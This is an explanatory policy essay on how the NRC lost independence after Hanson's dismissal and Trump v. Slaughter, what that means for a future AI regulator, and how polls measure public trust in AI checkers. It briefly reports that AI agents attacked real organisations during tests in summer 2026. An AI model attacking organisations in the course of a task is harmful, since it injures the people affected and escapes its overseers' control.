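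The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. In September 2026, after a 14-month review, the NRC approved construction of the first American BWRX-300, a small reactor. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) contrasts the 14 months with an earlier estimate of 36. The approval is good evidence that the NRC can move faster, but weaker evidence about the speed of reviews in general, because the NRC had already approved the site in 2019 and Canada's regulator had licensed the same design in 2025.

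### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029. Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes him as the first commissioner fired since the NRC was created. The email dismissing him gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

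The dismissal also worried some supporters of nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute (2025), which wants more reactors and faster licensing, said it raised serious questions about the administration's strategy. Investors in a plant that will run for 60 years may prefer a regulator whose decisions survive a change of president.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal appeared to break the law that let presidents remove commissioners only for cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection at the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from that commission because her service did not fit his priorities. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed Congress to protect the agency's commissioners.

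The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to voters. It concluded that officials who exercise that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The majority held that members of the Federal Trade Commission exercise executive power because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

The ruling does not mention Hanson's case, but the NRC also writes binding rules and penalises companies. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss NRC commissioners at will. The president can also threaten them with dismissal to make them submit major rules to the White House for review.

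The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans argued this makes regulators accountable to voters, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would make decisions about nuclear safety political. Both effects seem likely. Voters can blame a president for a bad regulator more easily than they can blame five commissioners with staggered terms. But they would probably learn that a regulator had become too lenient only after an accident, perhaps under a different president.

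The ruling probably prevents Congress from creating a powerful AI regulator whose head the president can't dismiss. This would apply to any body that could block a model's release or fine its developer. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal if they exercise "no part of the executive power". A body that only tested models and published the results, with no authority over companies, might qualify. If so, Congress would have to choose between an AI checker with legal powers and one whose director is protected from dismissal. Making the checker a non-profit, like the board that inspects American auditors, might not avoid this choice, because the Court limited job protections at that board in 2010.

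The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also limit a president's influence by requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. A president could still dismiss enough members to stop it from acting. With an AI regulator, this would block every release if developers needed its approval, but would let every model through if they could release a model once a deadline had passed, as under the American AI Security Act.

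### The NRC in 2026

The NRC's staff fell 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most of the net loss came from voluntary retirements. According to Freedom Bunker, which defends the reforms, the NRC dismissed only four people, and most of the people the auditors interviewed were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

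The remaining staff have had to rewrite 47 regulations while reviewing reactors. In a September letter, two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every formal objection its staff had filed against the changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Those objections could show whether specialists disagreed with their managers, which outsiders can't learn from the finished rules.

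A new rule partly reconnects the promotion and regulation of nuclear power, which Congress separated in 1974. Since October, companies applying for a commercial licence have been able to reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. The Energy Department, which inherited the old commission's promotional work, wants those projects to succeed. Trump had gone further in his order, telling the NRC not to revisit risks that the two departments had already addressed. The NRC insists that it will still review every application independently. Reusing data can save time, but the NRC will need enough experienced staff to spot bad data.

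Another rule, published on 17 November, limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. Unless the NRC receives significant objections, the committee will lose its regular review of the agency's safety research in February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It will also lose the right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change will let the committee concentrate on new and important safety questions. But the committee will depend more on the NRC to decide which questions those are.

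## Whom the public trusts to check AI systems

Most Americans want someone to check powerful AI systems before release, and more of them would choose independent experts to do it than would choose the government or the developers. About two-thirds have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Wanting checks, preferring a particular group to run them, and trusting the government to do it well are separate opinions, but journalists and even researchers sometimes report one as another.

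### Support for checks

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. The answers for and against independent review add up to 100%, so people with no opinion apparently had to pick a side, and some probably said yes.

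In a Quinnipiac University poll published after the White House Accord, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards (El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). In September 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

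Support for regulating AI is also broad outside the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which began in November 2024. According to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, 70% thought AI needed regulation. Only 43% considered current rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

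Some of these questions combine several proposals. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,228 Americans, and 73% supported an approach to regulation that included safety measures, security standards and approval by a government board before release, while only 7% preferred no regulation (Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*). Someone who liked the safety measures but distrusted the board might still have chosen that approach, so the result shows strong demand for rules but is weaker evidence of support for the board.

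### Who should run the checks

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of US adults said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The figures total more than 100% because many respondents chose more than one tester. Gallup carried out the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition.

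The 72% figure is hard to apply to real institutions because somebody has to appoint and pay the experts. Under the Illinois audit law, for example, the developer does both. A respondent who pictured a university scientist might not accept an auditor who hopes the company will hire them again next year, so supporters of private auditing can't assume that respondent agrees with them.

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The industry came first, which seems to contradict Gallup's survey, where it came last. However, the answers Fox reported did not include independent experts, and they split government into three options that together got 61%.

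The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies. These results fit Gallup's fairly well, but deciding whether to build a system is different from testing it.

A RAND survey illustrates how easily overseeing AI systems gets confused with operating them. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems 6 or higher. The next question, about increasingly capable systems, was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational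 and public-private partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues present these answers as views on who should oversee advanced AI. They argue that people find it easier to think about who runs a system than about how to govern it. That may be true, but people can want one body to run a system and another to govern it. Most passengers, for example, are happy for an airline to operate its aircraft but would not want it to certify them as safe.

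The title of the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* also goes further than its summary, which says that Americans, by that margin, support the White House's move to "establish safety procedures". The White House could establish procedures and leave the testing to someone else.

Support for government testing also depends on whether pollsters mention an alternative. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions. Afterwards, 79% favoured requiring these programs to pass a government test before use, compared with the 48% in Gallup's survey. The surveys used different questions and covered different programs, but their results are compatible, because someone who would rather have independent experts do the testing may still prefer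 a government test to none.

### Trust in one's own government

In the widest recent survey on this question, the Pew Research Center asked adults how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. Pew also surveyed 3,605 Americans that March.

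*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country, 55% of respondents had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, while 32% had little or none. In India 89% trusted their country to do so, compared with 22% in Greece. About two-thirds or more did in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Indonesia, Israel and South Africa. Inside Telecom nonetheless headlined its article on these results *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*.

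In the same survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China (Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*). The EU's AI Office could not yet inspect a model or seek a fine in early 2025, so people who trusted the EU were judging its general reputation, or perhaps the AI Act, rather than the Office's record.

There is even less evidence about whether people in Britain trust their government's AI testers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes an earlier KPMG study in which 45% of people in the UK had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, 70% in India and 86% in China. KPMG published the study in February 2023, nine months before the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute. There seems to be no 2026 survey of whether British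 people trust the institute.

In the United States, Pew has asked about government regulation in two ways, with very different results.

| Date | What Pew asked about | A lot or some | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Confidence in "the U.S. government" | 29% | 62% |
| March 2025 | Trust in "the U.S." | 44% | 47% |
| February 2026 | Confidence in "the U.S. government" | 25% | 67% |

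Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the 2024 and 2026 surveys asked how much confidence people had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". The positive answers in the table for those years are "a great deal", "quite a bit" and "some". Trust probably didn't rise by 15 points in seven months and then fall by 19. More likely, people feel warmer towards their country than towards its government, and the different answer scales may also have had an effect. Only the first and last rows are comparable enough to show a trend.

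All these questions are about regulating AI in general, which includes privacy, jobs and schools. A person could doubt the government on all of those and still believe its scientists can tell whether a model is good at hacking.

### The change of president and the incidents of 2026

Confidence in the government fell slightly overall between 2024 and 2026, but it fell much more among Democrats and rose among Republicans. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults with Pew's survey from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

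Democrats might have been reacting to the new administration's actions, such as dropping "safety" from the name of the federal testing centre, but they can't have been reacting to the centre's halt in publication, which came four months after the survey. Republicans became more confident over the same period, so much of the change probably comes from people trusting the government more when their own party runs it. In most of the countries Poushter and colleagues studied, supporters of the governing party were also more likely to trust their country to regulate AI.

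The effect extends to AI itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares surveys from late 2024 and August 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Pew repeats its question in 2027, the answers may show whether control of Congress matters as well as control of the presidency.

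It is hard to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, changed public trust in the checkers, because nobody seems to have asked the same survey question before and after. Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, which was too early to capture a reaction, and Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives no new figures on who should do the testing.

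Some related questions do cover the right months. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov got the same figure in late July, and AP-NORC got 64% in September. The incidents could still have shifted opinion modestly in either direction, because the polls differ in design. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three reported answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents.

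The Rutgers surveys are more useful because they repeated their questions. The share of people who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, although overall confidence in it barely changed. But the first survey was in 2024, so the anger could have grown long before the incidents.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September, after the incidents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and tended not to think companies would manage it responsibly on their own. Four months earlier, CBS News had found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. Many people evidently want the government involved even though they expect it to do badly.

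### How much respondents know

Few people have a reason to follow the bodies that test AI, and only one survey described here, the AI Policy Institute's, named such a body. It found that 56% wanted Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing centre was then called. Support was 63% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans, and many in both parties were unsure. People can also support authorising an office without trusting its work.

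People's knowledge of AI is uneven too. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 68% of Americans called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about it. But in the Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues, about half of the people felt they didn't understand AI or when and how it was used. When Pew asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and fewer than 1% AI agents. Agents caused the incidents of 2026, and testers now spend much of their time testing agents.

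People with weak opinions are easily influenced by the answers a poll offers. In April 2026 Fox News asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In an NBC News poll, which Particle.news' *NBC Poll* summarises, only 19% chose the Democrats and 20% the Republicans, while 33% said neither and 24% said both were about the same. Fox's figures would suggest that nearly everyone trusts one party more on AI, but most voters in NBC's poll did not choose either.

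### Trust and trustworthiness

Even a perfectly worded survey would measure only how much people trust a checker. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude other people take, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether the checker is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She therefore rejects the common aim of increasing trust. She thinks people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and that they need evidence they can use to do so.

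She also points out that it makes little sense to ask whether we trust someone without saying what for. We might trust a laboratory to measure a model's hacking skills accurately but not to publish the result if a minister objected. A single question about trust in "the government" combines these two kinds of trust.

The public may trust a checker that does its job poorly. In China, 86% of survey respondents expressed confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. They may be right, but they have little evidence because the regulator publishes so little about its reviews. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster. In the United States, calling an auditor "independent" might win public support even if the auditor depended on one developer for most of its income.

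People can distrust even a good checker. The UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed account of its own mistakes after its July tests went wrong. The report is in some ways a reason to trust the institute more, because outsiders can better judge a body that discloses its failures than one that publishes nothing, though someone who read only the headlines might reasonably trust it less. Government testers also face wider distrust. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies, which could lead people to dismiss an accurate report on a dangerous model.

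Pollsters could test whether people's trust changes when they know more about who checks AI systems. They could ask a randomly chosen half of a sample how much they trust the federal testing centre, a private auditor and a university laboratory to report a dangerous model. The other half would answer the same question after reading a few lines on who appoints, pays and can dismiss each checker, and what each is allowed to see. If the two halves gave similar answers, trust would seem to depend more on reputation or party than on the safeguards that make a checker trustworthy.
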